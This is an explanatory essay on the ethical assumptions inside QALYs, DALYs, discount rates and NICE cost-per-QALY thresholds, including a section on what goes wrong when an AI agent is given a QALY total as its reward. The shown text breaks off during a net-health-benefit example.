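# Value judgments hidden inside welfare metrics an AI might optimize

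## How QALYs and DALYs are built, and when a measure contains a value judgment

A welfare metric is a number meant to express how well people fare. Governments, charities and researchers use such metrics to compare outcomes and choose between actions. The two that health economists use most are the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which put length of life and state of health on a single scale. To build that scale, someone has to decide how much illness is as bad as a given amount of early death, and philosophers and economists have argued for decades over how to do this. The argument applies to artificial intelligence when designers give a system the goal of maximizing one of these metrics or something like it.

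Suppose a health ministry can pay for a hepatitis treatment or a measles vaccination campaign, but not both. The treatment would prevent an estimated 40 cases of liver failure and the campaign 3,000 cases of measles, but the ministry can't tell from these counts which is worse. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) use these two programmes in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* to explain why cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the health a programme produces with its cost, needs a unit that works for any disease. With both results in QALYs or DALYs, the ministry can compare how much health each programme produces for the money.

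### Two formulas and one patient

One QALY is a year lived in full health. An analyst takes the time a person spends in each state of health, multiplies it by a weight for that state, and adds up the results:

```
QALYs = (years in state A × weight of A) + (years in state B × weight of B) + ...
```

Full health has a weight of 1 and being dead a weight of 0. Most illnesses have weights in between, though a state people consider worse than being dead can have a negative weight.

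The DALY measures loss, so the aim is to avert DALYs rather than to gain them. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. The total has two parts, years of life lost to early death (YLL) and years lived with disability (YLD):

```
DALYs = YLL + YLD
YLL   = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death
YLD   = cases × disability weight × years with the condition
```

A disability weight of 0 means full health and a weight of 1 means a state as bad as being dead, the reverse of the weights in a QALY. "Health-state weight" is a general term for both.

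A hypothetical patient falls ill at 50 and, without treatment, lives ten more years at a quality weight of 0.7, which gives her 10 × 0.7 = 7 QALYs. With a disability weight of 0.3, she also has 10 × 0.3 = 3 years lived with disability. If the analyst's life table gives a 60-year-old another 29 years, her death at 60 adds 29 years of life lost, for a total of 32 DALYs. With treatment, she would live fifteen years at a quality weight of 0.9, for 13.5 QALYs, a gain of 6.5. At a disability weight of 0.1, she would have 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 years lived with disability. She would die at 65, when the table gives another 25 years, so her total would be 26.5 DALYs and the treatment would avert 5.5.

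The same treatment for the same woman gains 6.5 QALYs but averts only 5.5 DALYs. The difference comes from the reference life expectancy, the lifespan against which the analyst counts a death as early. A QALY calculation stops when the patient dies, while a DALY calculation also compares her age at death with the life expectancy for someone of that age. In the reference table, that is 89 for people who have reached 60 and 90 for people who have reached 65, so living five more years reduces her years of life lost by only four. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work by Airoldi and Morton on this difference, which can change the estimated benefit of a real programme.

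The example is simplified in taking each disability weight to be one minus the quality weight. Analysts sometimes convert this way, but Turner and colleagues advise them to acknowledge it as a limitation. The two kinds of weight measure different things, and a Belgian comparison found that the relationship between them always runs in the same direction but isn't linear. The example also leaves out discounting (giving benefits less weight the later they come) and the age weighting that older DALYs included.

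Even simply multiplying years by a weight requires assumptions. The weight of a health state must not depend on how long a person stays in it. People must be willing to give up the same fraction of their remaining life for a cure whether they have five years left or fifty. They must also be neutral about risk, valuing one extra year for certain the same as a coin toss between no extra years and two. Turner and colleagues report that studies of such survival gambles consistently find people who are not neutral. Economists know this and use the formula anyway, mostly because a single comparable number is so useful, but the attitudes it assumes away still affect the weights when researchers measure them.

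### Where the weights come from

The patient's 0.7 had to come from somebody's judgment. Economists have usually obtained such numbers by offering people a trade and finding the point at which they are indifferent between the two options. Wiedermann and Frick (2014) describe three ways of doing this in *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*.

In a standard gamble, an interviewer asks a person to choose between staying in a state of ill health for certain and taking a gamble that ends in either full health or death. The interviewer varies the odds until the person has no preference. If that happens when the gamble offers an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death, the state has a weight of 0.8.

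In a time trade-off, the person gives up years of life instead of safety. Someone who finds ten years with frequent headaches exactly as good as seven years in full health gives frequent headaches a weight of 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7.

In a person trade-off, the respondent judges benefits to other people, playing a funder with two programmes of equal cost. One would give 100 healthy people an extra year of life, and the other would free some number of people from a chronic condition for a year. If the respondent finds them equally good when the second reaches 400 people, each of those 400 gains a quarter of a healthy year, and the condition has a weight of 1 − 100/400, or 0.75.

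(The Global Burden of Disease study, the source of the standard disability weights, used the person trade-off in 1996 but now mainly asks people which of two described individuals is healthier. Whether patients or the general public should answer such questions is a dispute of its own.)

The three methods often give clearly different numbers for the same illness, which suggests that they don't all measure the same quantity. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations* contains a simple explanation: an answer reflects both how much people dislike the illness and how they feel about what they would have to give up to escape it.

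In the standard gamble, people give up safety. Those who hate to gamble with their lives will accept only a small risk of death, even to escape a state they find miserable, and their caution pushes the weight up. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, tried to separate this caution from the judgment about health. They had 99 students in Rotterdam value three states of imperfect health by both the standard gamble and the time trade-off, for an illness that begins at 50 and leaves twenty years to live. Earlier research had found higher weights from the gamble than from the time trade-off, and the students' weights also differed significantly between the methods. The researchers then used further choices to measure how much more heavily each student weighed losses than gains, how far the student distorted probabilities, and how the value of additional years declined. Once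 they corrected for these factors, the differences disappeared for all three states.

The size of such a correction is easy to see in a simple case. Let p be the chance of full health at which a person is undecided, and let λ be how many times more heavily that person weighs a loss than a gain. Leaving distorted probabilities aside, the corrected weight is

```
p / (p + λ × (1 − p))
```

With λ = 1, this is p. For someone who answers 0.8 but weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, it is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.67. Which number belongs in a QALY depends on whether dread of loss is a distortion to remove or part of what the person cares about, and an experiment cannot settle that. Lipman and colleagues call the effect a bias but say explicitly that they are not claiming it is irrational.

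Time trade-off answers depend on attitudes to duration. *Health and happiness research topics*, a series of posts on measuring health and wellbeing, gives the example of a person who would give up 2 years out of 10 to avoid a severe state, which gives a weight of 0.8, but 20 years out of 40 to avoid the same state, which gives a weight of 0.5. People may feel they could tolerate the state for a while, perhaps until their children have grown up, but not after that. A preference for having good years sooner rather than later also affects the answers.

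The person trade-off adds a view about how to distribute benefits among people. In *Trading people versus trading time*, Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005) gave the same respondents a time trade-off and then a person trade-off. They recruited respondents at places including an airport and a laundromat in the American Midwest, and asked 22 of them about saving lives. These respondents first compared two imaginary friends, one living 50 years with paraplegia and the other living fewer years in perfect health. Someone who judged 40 healthy years equal to the 50 years with paraplegia gave paraplegia a weight of 0.8, which implies that saving 125 people with paraplegia is as good as saving 100 people without it. The median answer implied a figure of 130 people with paraplegia. The interviewers then asked directly how many people with paraplegia they would have to save from a deadly infection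 to match saving 100 healthy people, and 91% gave the two groups equal value.

The respondents thought aloud, which gives some evidence of why their answers differed between the methods. Only one of the 22 brought up a principle such as the equality of lives during the time trade-off, while 68% did during the person trade-off. One woman explained that she thought the earlier question was about how the condition would affect her, and the later one was about how she valued two groups of people. This was a small convenience sample, and the researchers found no significant gap between the methods in two other groups of about the same size, which compared curing people with saving lives or one cure with another. Concern for equality seems to have entered mainly when both groups would otherwise die.

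So an economist who chooses a method also chooses which of these attitudes will affect the weights. Erik Nord, a health economist, championed the person trade-off for an ethical reason. He argued that QALYs guide how resources are shared among people and so should take account of distribution. Another researcher might choose the time trade-off because respondents find it easier, and then it is less clear whether the weights contain a value judgment.

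### Five economists and an apartment

The philosopher Schroeder, in *Value choices in summary measures of population health*, noticed that people who argue about values in health metrics rarely say what it takes for a measure to have a value in it. Discounting is a good test. At 3% a year, a healthy year that comes two decades from now counts for about 0.55 of a healthy year today. Some economists think this treats future health as less important, and others deny that it has to. Schroeder imagines five economists who all discount the future benefits of a vaccine programme at 3%:

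- Alice has read a good study that puts the yearly chance of a cheap cure, which would make the vaccine pointless, at 3%.
- Bob thinks there is a 3% chance each year that the world will end.
- Carol thinks that the results stop making sense without a discount rate.
- David copied the equation out of a textbook, and it had 3% in it.
- Ellen thinks that our political duties to people alive now are stronger than our duties to later generations.

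All five would publish the same figure. Schroeder thinks Alice has clearly made no value choice and Ellen clearly has. The other cases are harder to classify. Bob relies on a factual belief, but the belief is absurd, and a better defence of his rate might have to rely on Ellen's reasons. David may have adopted a value judgment from the textbook if its author thought like Ellen.

Whether Carol is making an ethical claim depends on what she means by "not making sense". Her case resembles a real problem that economists call the Keeler–Cretin paradox. If an analyst discounts costs but not health benefits, a programme can look more cost-effective the longer the government puts it off. Carol is making an ethical claim, perhaps without noticing, if she means that nobody should postpone health spending forever, but not if she means only that her sums contradict each other.

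Schroeder uses the strictest definition available, under which a measure is value-laden if people adopted it, or structured it in a particular way, for value-based reasons. Only Ellen's discounting clearly qualifies. The definition is strict partly so that people who think the DALY is nearly value-free can't object that it is too broad, and Schroeder still counts at least eight respects in which versions of the DALY are value-laden. The definition also focuses on motives to match a common worry about values in science, which is that researchers might bend their results towards their politics or pass off ethical opinions as expertise.

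A drawback of the strict definition is that it depends on motives, which a table of results doesn't show. David and Ellen produce the same table. If the 3% rate causes a vaccine programme to be rejected, David's lack of opinion about future generations doesn't make the children who go without the vaccine any better off. Schroeder allows for wider definitions that would include David, Bob and some versions of Carol, and people affected by a decision have good reason to prefer one of those. The strict definition is still useful for distinguishing a value that went into building a measure from a value that comes in when somebody acts on it, which people often confuse.

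Schroeder illustrates the difference with a search for an apartment. Someone can measure the floor area of several apartments without assuming that a square foot of closet is worth as much as a square foot of kitchen. But if they then rent the largest one based on floor area alone, they are treating every square foot as equally valuable.

Health economists use the slogan "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY" to mean that a QALY counts the same whoever gains it and however they gain it. Turner and colleagues list this among the assumptions of the conventional QALY framework, but Schroeder argues that it need not be part of the measure. An analyst can add up healthy years at 20 and at 90 without an opinion on whether they matter equally, just as one can add the number of closets to the number of kitchens. Such an opinion becomes necessary only when somebody picks the programme with the larger total.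 This seems right about what a healthy year is worth and to whom, but it does not make the health-state weights in a QALY neutral, since those are valuations of illness from the start.

### From a measure to an objective

An AI system's objective is whatever its designers build it or tell it to maximize or minimize. If the system is an agent that learns by trial and error, the designers write the objective as a reward function, a formula that scores each outcome. The agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well, and eventually behaves in whatever way it has found to earn the highest score. A consideration that the designers left out of the formula does not affect what the agent learns, unless it correlates with something they included.

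Suppose the ministry's hepatitis treatment would gain 950 QALYs and its measles campaign 1,000. A minister can treat these figures as one input and still fund the hepatitis treatment, perhaps because those patients are sicker or lost out last year. If the ministry instead trains an agent to allocate the budget, with a reward of one point per QALY gained, the agent has no reason to choose anything but the measles campaign, or anything but the larger total in each later year. The QALY itself doesn't specify whether a year for one person matters as much as a year for another, but using it as the reward makes the agent treat those years as equal when it decides whom to help.

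A committee that always funded the larger total would follow the same rule without any software. But a committee can make an exception when a case looks wrong, while an agent's designers have to decide in advance how it will use the number, for cases they have not seen. They may not think of this as an ethical decision. A designer who picks QALYs because the data were easy to get is in David's position, and the agent will still treat every year as equal.

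Brock (1998), in *Ethical Issues in the Development of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, uses the Health Utilities Index to show how far such a rule can depart from what people intended. On this scale for weighting states of health, a person who needs glasses or a hearing aid but is otherwise well has a weight of 0.95. Removing that need for a year therefore gains 0.05 of a QALY, and doing so for 20 people gains one QALY, as much as keeping a healthy person alive for that year. Brock doubts that anyone who helped set the 0.95 weight intended this, and thinks they would reject the trade if asked. An agent that earned one point per QALY would be indifferent between the two options, and if it could help 21 people instead of 20, it would let the one person die.

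The weight may suit the purpose people had in mind. Brock accepts using such weights to compare treatments for the same patients, where whoever bears the loss also gets the gain. Problems arise from using them to rank programmes that help different people, and from then maximizing the total. Maximizing assumes a utilitarian standard of justice, on which only the sum of benefits matters and not who receives them, and Brock regards this as the weakest part of utilitarianism. The agent's designers also adopt a view about risk if they train it to maximize its average score. It will then be indifferent between a certain extra year for a patient and a coin toss between none and two, though studies of real people have repeatedly failed to find this neutrality.

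Designers can write a different formula into the reward function, for example by giving extra weight to gains for the severely ill, as some health economists already do. That would replace one view about whom to favour with another. Brock discusses two broader responses. One is to use the measure only to choose among treatments for the same people, so that an agent might advise on a patient's care but never divide a budget. The other, which Nord proposed, is to set the weights by asking how people would trade off gains to some against gains to others.

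The interviews by Damschroder and colleagues give an idea of how much could depend on that. In the life-saving group, the median time trade-off answer was that a year with paraplegia is worth about 0.77 of a healthy year. Suppose an agent with that weight in its reward function could save either 120 people with paraplegia or 100 people without it, each for one year. It would save the 100, because saving them scores 100 points and saving the 120 scores about 92. But 20 of the 22 people whose answers produced the weight had valued the two groups' lives equally when an interviewer asked them directly, and on that view the agent should have saved the 120.

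## The DALY in the Global Burden of Disease study

Unlike David, who had no reason for his 3%, the people who built the first DALYs had reasons for nearly every number, and they published them. Many of those reasons were ethical. The DALYs were built for the Global Burden of Disease study, which the World Bank commissioned in the early 1990s to estimate how much health the world had lost in 1990 to more than 100 diseases and injuries. As *The evolution of the Global Burden of Disease framework* recounts, researchers then combined the estimates with evidence on cost-effectiveness to recommend packages of treatments for countries at different stages of development. Fox-Rushby (2002), in *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making*, reports that more than 20 low- and middle-income countries planned basic health services with this kind of analysis, and that the World Bank often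 based health loans on the results.

### Ethical reasons for the 1990 design

Christopher Murray, who led the study, called the DALY's main assumptions "social choices". *Quantifying the burden of disease* (Murray, 1994) discusses four of them: how many years a death takes away, how much a year of life matters at each age, how bad a disability is compared with death, and how heavily to discount the future.

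Murray rejected counting the years lost to a death by how much longer the person would have lived. His reason, in an example that Schroeder quotes, was that a 40-year-old woman in Kigali could expect fewer further years than a 40-year-old woman in Paris, so her death would add less to the global burden of disease. If the figures were 30 years and 42, seven deaths in Kigali would count for as much as five in Paris, because women in Kigali already faced more threats to their health.

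Murray instead counted the same loss, about 43.5 years, for every woman who died at 40, and described this as egalitarian. The team took the number from a model life table with a life expectancy at birth of 82.5 years for women, which matched that of women in Japan, then the highest of any country. The team used 80 years for men. Japanese men had a lower life expectancy than that, but the team attributed part of the gap between the sexes to men's riskier behaviour and kept only the 2.5 years it considered biological.

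Fox-Rushby reports the complaint that the shared standard is itself unfair because it gives more weight to older people in rich countries than to younger people in poor ones. The complaint makes most sense for deaths late in life. In the 1990 table, a woman who dies at 75 loses 12 years of life, and rich countries have far more deaths at that age. The study treated Kigali and Paris equally when estimating the burden of disease, but the recommended method for cost-effectiveness analysis went back to national life expectancy, at least for short programmes in countries with stable death rates. This would make little difference to a ministry choosing among programmes within Rwanda, but a donor choosing between countries would again be using the figures that Murray had found unfair.

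For the value of a year at each age, the team used an exponential function:

```
weight at age x = C × x × e^(−βx),   with C = 0.1658 and β = 0.04
```

The weight rises from 0 at birth to a peak at 1/β = 25 years and then declines slowly. C scales the curve, and the team set it so that age weighting left the world's total burden unchanged. A healthy year counts for 0.16 at age 1, 0.68 at 5, 1.52 at 25, 0.90 at 60 and 0.54 at 80.

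Murray justified the age weighting by arguing that the young and the old depend on the adults in between. People aged 20 to 40 are more likely to be looking after small children or elderly relatives, and they tend to earn more, so their illnesses also harm others. This values a year of someone's health partly for its usefulness to other people, which not everyone will accept in a measure of disease. The weighting also makes the published figures easy to misread. The study attributed 28 million lost years of life to malaria, but as Schroeder points out, that total was weighted, so it differs from the number of calendar years lost to malaria.

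Murray supported discounting future health at 3% a year mainly because he worried that, without it, people alive now might have to make excessive sacrifices for later generations. Suppose a campaign could eradicate a disease that costs a country one healthy year every year, forever. If future health counts in full, the benefit is unlimited and would justify any cost today. At 3%, the total is about 33 healthy years (1 ÷ 0.03), which a government can compare with other things it might buy. Fox-Rushby lists other arguments from supporters: people prefer benefits sooner, they run a small risk of dying in any year, and each additional year of life may be worth a little less than the one before.

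The argument from sacrifice concerns generations, but the formula also discounts within a single life. When a girl dies at 5, the later years she loses are her own, and counting them in full requires no sacrifice for a later generation. Critics also told the team that 3% was arbitrary and unlikely to match preferences around the world. Some thought the team was inconsistent to reject human capital theory, which values people by what they produce, as a basis for age weights but rely on it to discount future time.

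To set the disability weights, a small group of health professionals used person trade-offs to judge 22 conditions. The team then sorted several hundred other diseases into seven severity bands built around those conditions. Brock objects that judging how much a condition reduces quality of life isn't a matter of professional expertise, and that health professionals may have biases that ordinary people don't share.

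Each condition also had one disability weight for the whole world. Murray held that age and sex were the only facts about a person, apart from health, that should affect the burden, so paraplegia counted the same in a mountainous country with no provision for wheelchairs as in a city full of ramps and lifts. He thought this too gave the DALY an egalitarian flavour. But while the shared life expectancy raises the count for deaths in poor countries, a shared disability weight can lower the count for illnesses there, because it leaves out how much harder a condition may be to live with.

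### What a death at 5, 25 or 60 counts for

For a death at age a, with L years remaining in the reference table and a discount rate r of 0.03, the 1990 formula takes each lost year, multiplies it by its age weight and its discount, and adds up the results:

```
years of life lost = ∫ C × x × e^(−βx) × e^(−r(x − a)) dx,   from x = a to x = a + L
```

The women's table gave roughly 78 more years at age 5, 58 at 25 and 25 at 60. With those figures, one death counts for the following number of years:

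| Age at death | Neither weight | Discounting only | Age weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78 | 30.1 | 85.6 | 36.6 |
| 25 | 58 | 27.5 | 60.1 | 32.8 |
| 60 | 25 | 17.6 | 16.7 | 12.3 |

Age weights do not reduce the count for the death of a five-year-old, even though a year at that age has a low weight. A child who dies also loses the years around 25, whose high weights more than make up for the low weights at either end of life. The low weight at age 5 reduces the count for a year of childhood illness. A year with a condition whose disability weight is 0.5 counts as about 0.34 of a year lost at age 5 and 0.76 at age 25.

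Discounting makes a larger difference to deaths. It removes 48 of the child's 78 years but only about 7 of the 25 years that the woman of 60 loses, because so much of the child's loss is far in the future. One hundred deaths at age 5 count for as much as 312 deaths at 60 with neither weight, 171 with discounting alone, and 299 with both. The two choices nearly cancel for this pair of ages, and someone who compared only the first and last columns might conclude that neither matters much. They don't cancel when a newborn girl is compared with a woman of 25. The newborn's death counts for 42% more without the weights, but with both weights the two deaths count almost equally, at 33.1 and 32.8.

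These columns are all DALYs, and researchers have published results in more than one of them. *Systematic review of general burden of disease studies using disability-adjusted life years* lists national studies that apply both discounting and age weights, and others that only discount. Fox-Rushby complains that analysts rarely report which assumptions they used or test whether their results depend on them. A reader who sees only that a disease caused 1,000 DALYs can't tell whether it killed about 13 five-year-olds or about 33.

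### The 2010 revision

Murray, Vos and colleagues (2012) published the study's first comprehensive update since the 1990 edition, with estimates for 2010. By then they had dropped both age weights and discounting. They no longer accepted the argument about sacrifice between generations, and they now described the DALY as "a strict summary measure of population health" (quoted in Schroeder). A healthy year would count as one year at any age or date, and users of the results could decide whether some years mattered more.

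The team also stopped using different life expectancies for men and women. In the 1990 tables, a newborn boy's death counted as 2.5 fewer years lost than a newborn girl's. If the 2.5 years were a good estimate of a biological difference, this was a factual claim. The team removed the gap partly on the factual ground that the observed difference in life expectancy was narrowing. It also saw no reason for society to have lower aspirations for men's health than for women's, which, as Schroeder says, is an ethical reason. If men's bodies do wear out slightly sooner, the revised DALY counts the difference as health that men have lost.

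The new reference table set life expectancy at birth at 86 years for everyone. The team built it from the lowest death rate recorded at each age in any sizeable country, so the standard rises when the healthiest places become healthier. By the 2019 edition it was about 88.9 years. A newborn boy's death therefore counted for almost nine more years in that edition than in the first. The method has otherwise stayed much the same. *Differences across the lifespan between females and males*, an analysis of the 2021 edition, still uses one global life expectancy for all deaths.

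The team replaced the professionals' trade-offs with surveys that asked members of the public which of two described people was healthier. The weight for blindness fell from 0.6 to about 0.2. The respondents and the question changed together, so the drop can't be attributed to the wording alone, but it is plausible that many people consider a blind person disadvantaged but not unhealthy. Restoring someone's sight for ten years averts 6 DALYs under the old weight and about 2 under the new one.

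A less conspicuous change was to when disability is counted. *Quantifying burden of disease to support public health policy in Belgium* describes the two methods. The 1990 study multiplied the year's new cases (incidence) by how long they would last and by the disability weight. The 2010 study multiplied the number of people who had the condition (prevalence) by the disability weight, without including duration.

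Suppose a virus causes paralysis, with a disability weight of 0.3, in two countries. In the first, the virus is gone, but 1,000 people still live with paralysis from an old epidemic. In the second, which had no cases before, 1,000 people become paralysed this year and will live another 40 years. Counting by prevalence, both countries lose 300 healthy years this year. Counting by incidence, the first loses none and the second loses 12,000. A government deciding whether to vaccinate needs the incidence figure, while the prevalence figure suits one planning wheelchairs and home care. Murray defended counting by incidence because it showed current trends in disease, and he and his colleagues defended counting by prevalence because it showed who needed services. Schroeder considers both to be value choices, since each puts one use of the data ahead of another.

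The change left an asymmetry in the total. If a car crash kills the driver and paralyses the passenger, the driver's whole lost future goes into this year's DALYs, while the passenger's paralysis adds 0.3 this year and the rest in later years. This evens out over time if crashes are equally common every year, but if they are becoming more or less common, a single year's ranking of fatal against disabling conditions can mislead.

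### Combined illnesses, stillbirths and cancers

Many people have more than one illness, and surveys can't cover every combination. The analyst needs a rule for combining the weights. For two conditions that each have a weight of 0.2, the two versions of the study used different rules:

```
1990:  0.2 + 0.2                    = 0.40
2010:  1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.2)    = 0.36
```

Neither addition nor multiplication is right in general. Being both deaf and blind is probably worse than the sum of the two, while losing a foot may add little for someone who already uses a wheelchair. The 2010 team chose multiplication as the best approximation. Murray had considered that kind of correction for the 1990 study and rejected it as unfair. If a second illness adds less than a first, going blind counts for less in a population where many people are already disabled, and the same event seems to cause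 more burden among the better off. He kept addition, though he acknowledged it could produce nonsense. Six conditions weighted 0.2 each add up to 1.2, which would make a living person worse off than a dead one, whereas multiplication gives 0.74.

The choice affects who benefits from treatment. With multiplication, curing one of the two illnesses averts 0.16 of a DALY a year instead of 0.2, so curing it in five people who have both illnesses counts the same as curing it in four people who have only that one. Murray's objection to this resembles his argument about Kigali and Paris, since in both cases he refused to let a loss count for less because the person was already badly off. The revision kept that principle for deaths but dropped it for combined illnesses. A wish to describe health more accurately doesn't seem to explain both decisions.

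Another rule is that DALYs count deaths only after live birth. With the 2019 table, a girl who dies an hour after birth adds about 89 years to the global burden, while one who dies an hour before birth adds none. Schroeder mentions a proposal by Jamison and colleagues to treat deaths before birth as continuous with deaths soon after it. This would remove the jump but require someone to decide how much a death counts at each stage of pregnancy.

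The study's best-known results are its lists of the leading causes of lost health, and these depend on how the team groups diseases. For the 2010 results, the team divided cancers by the part of the body they affect, and the highest-ranked, lung cancer, came 22nd. All cancers together would have ranked first. The top ten included both broad groups, such as lower respiratory infections, and single diseases, such as malaria. Murray and his colleagues acknowledged that the choice of groups was open to debate and that the rankings influence which diseases people treat as priorities. They said they had grouped conditions by their significance for health programmes and public health.

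Schroeder is less certain about the grouping of diseases than about the other choices, but thinks values very probably played a part, because people disagree about what public health programmes are for. Someone who wants to reduce inequality might group diseases differently from someone who wants to save as many years as possible. Users can at least reverse this choice, since regrouping doesn't alter the number of DALYs for any disease, and anybody with the detailed figures can add up the cancers. Disability weights are harder to undo, because nobody can recover the 1990 weight for blindness from a table that uses the 2010 one.

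### The dispute over neutrality

In the late 1990s the economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson found both age weighting and discounting unacceptable. They also complained that the DALY's supporters had failed to distinguish between measuring the burden of disease and allocating resources, which require different information and different value judgments. The revision removed both weights and left allocation to others, which met some of the critics' demands and looks like at least partial agreement with them.

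People who want a measure free of values argue that health economists have no special expertise in ethics, that decisions about whose health matters more belong to elected governments, and that a number mixing facts with priorities may confuse the officials who use it. The health economist Alan Williams argued instead that ethical slogans stay vague until somebody puts numbers on them, and that only then can a health service apply them consistently and check whether it has done so. Critics could attack age weights partly because they were set out in a formula, which peaked at age 25. If ministers favour young adults informally, finding out by how much is much harder.

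The later criticism is that the revised DALY still contains values and that calling it a measure of health makes them harder to notice. Schroeder supplies most of the evidence. He has some sympathy with building values into health measures and objects mainly to people not knowing which ones are there. Researchers who use DALYs often mention four value choices or fewer, usually age weights, discounting, disability weights and perhaps life expectancy. A reader who has seen only such a list would reasonably think the 2010 revision had solved most of the problem.

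Schroeder's apartment example is a good defence of the team's age weights and discounting, but not of its reference life expectancy. To describe only what happened, the team could have estimated how long each person would otherwise have lived, though this is difficult. Murray considered doing so and decided against it because he found the results unfair. The years of life lost in a DALY are therefore the gap between a person's age at death and a goal for how long people should live. The team can calculate that gap accurately once it has set the goal, but it chose the same goal for rich and poor countries, and later for both sexes, for moral reasons. Those reasons may well be good, but the DALY still measures how far the world falls short of a particular ideal.

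The philosopher Daniel Hausman made a deeper objection in his 2015 book *Valuing Health*. The revised disability weights are supposed to express quantities of health, as a thermometer reading expresses a temperature, and Hausman argued that there is no such quantity. Brock's discussion of older questionnaires, some of which score different aspects of health separately, helps explain why someone might think so. If one population scores higher than another on some aspects and lower on others, the scores alone don't show which is better off overall. Somebody first has to make a value judgment about how much each aspect matters.

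The team holds that people compare amounts of health all the time. We can easily say that someone with a mild cold is healthier than someone bedridden with pneumonia, because pneumonia is worse in almost every way. But the weights also have to rank conditions like blindness and depression, each of which is worse in some respects, and measure how far apart they are. Asking who is healthier also can't place a condition on a scale that ends at death. To do that, the 2010 team asked some respondents to compare the benefits of programmes that save lives with those of programmes that prevent illness. This method is close to the person trade-off, which the team had otherwise abandoned.

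Schroeder finds Hausman persuasive but still wouldn't call the new weights value-laden on his strict definition, because the team was sincerely trying to measure a quantity, even if no such quantity exists. He compares the team to Bob, who discounted because he expected the world to end. The team's sincerity makes little difference to anyone deciding between a clinic for eye surgery and one for depression. If Hausman is right, the respondents could only answer by judging which condition was worse to have, and the decision would be based on those value judgments, presented as measurements of health.

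### Discount rates in British health policy

A study that only measures lost health can leave out discounting. A government that pays now for health benefits later has to compare the two somehow, and if it doesn't discount, it has in effect chosen a rate of zero. In the United Kingdom the finance ministry, HM Treasury, sets the rates in the Green Book, its guidance on judging whether public spending is worthwhile. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, explain the standard rate that was in force when they wrote:

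```
rate = δ + μ × g + L
     = 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%
```

δ is a preference for benefits simply because they come sooner, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person, and μ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. L allows for catastrophes. The rate for health was 1.5%, the same sum without μ × g. The reasoning was that if people are richer in 2046, they will get less from another pound than we do, but no less from another healthy year.

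The discount rate for drugs has been different again. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments to pay for, and *Question to the HM Treasury*, on the site Parallel Parliament, contrasts the Green Book's 1.5% with the 3.5% that NICE applied in a consultation on its methods. A healthy year 20 years from now counts for 0.74 of one today at 1.5%, but only 0.50 at 3.5%. A treatment that costs money now and prevents illness in 20 years could easily be judged worth funding at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

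Freeman and Groom recommended ending the separate health rate. Departments would convert each future year's health into money, then discount it at 3%, like any other benefit. To set that rate, Freeman and Groom lowered expected growth to 1.5%, raised μ to 1.25 and subtracted half a point for the chance of rare economic disasters, which gave 1.875%. They settled on 2% after comparing this with bond yields, a survey and foreign guidelines, then added 1% for the ordinary risks of public projects. Departments would use 1.5% for programmes such as pandemic preparedness, because these pay off when society is doing badly and needs the benefit most.

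They objected to the old health rate because it complicated comparisons between departments, not because they thought it was strictly wrong. They expected results to change little if the money value of health rose by 2% a year. At a discount rate of 3%, the healthy year 20 years away counts for about 0.82 of one today if the value rises at 2%, but only 0.55 if it doesn't rise at all. So the judgment about future health would move from the discount rate to the price of health, where fewer people might look for it. Freeman and Groom accept 2% as a possible default but want researchers to estimate how much more people will pay for health as their incomes grow. Such research can't settle whether the government should value health by willingness to pay.

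Economists also disagree about whether people are impatient for health in the way they are for money. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a November 2026 discussion, Matthew Taylor says that people generally want good experiences sooner. His colleague Hayden Holmes replies that people cannot save or trade health as they can money, and that many would accept slightly worse health now for better health in old age. If Holmes is right, a positive δ may poorly describe how people think about their own health, even if it suits decisions about roads.

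The government has since lowered the headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. The Treasury published a revised edition of *The Green Book* with the changes to discounting on 28 October 2026.

Freeman and Groom also advised against sensitivity analysis on the discount rate, which means recalculating a result at other rates to see whether the conclusion changes. Fox-Rushby, by contrast, had wanted everyone who uses DALYs to test their assumptions routinely. Freeman and Groom think a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. For projects that affect later generations, they would publish the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that people can discuss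 fairness separately. These yearly figures would let an outsider try another rate, which most published DALY totals don't allow. But the outsider would have to do the calculation, and a minister who saw only the official total wouldn't learn that a vaccine programme passes at 1.5% and fails at 3%.

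## The QALY in drug coverage decisions and the charge of disability discrimination

The discount rate affects how many QALYs a drug seems to gain, but a health service also has to decide how much to pay for each one. In England, NICE's committees divide a new drug's extra cost, relative to existing care, by its extra QALYs and compare the result with a threshold. When a committee recommends a drug, regulations require the health service to fund it, normally within three months.

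Until 2026 the threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 the government announced an increase to between £25,000 and £35,000, which NICE now applies to new appraisals and those under way. NICE does not use an exact cut-off, according to its appraisal manual (NICE, 2022, last updated March 2026). Below £25,000, a committee normally approves a drug if it trusts the estimate. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it also considers how uncertain the estimate is, whether the QALYs miss some benefit, and how the drug would affect health inequalities. Above £35,000, it needs an increasingly strong case. Treatments for ultra-rare diseases have a separate range, from £100,000 to £300,000.

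### What other patients give up

Suppose a drug costs an extra £60,000 per patient and gains 2 QALYs. At £30,000 per QALY, it would have been at the top of the old range and is in the middle of the new one. NICE also asks for the result as a net health benefit:

```
net health benefit = QALYs gained − extra cost / threshold

at £25,000:   2 − 60,000 / 25,000 = −0.4
at £35,000:   2 − 60,000 / 35,000 = +0.3
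```

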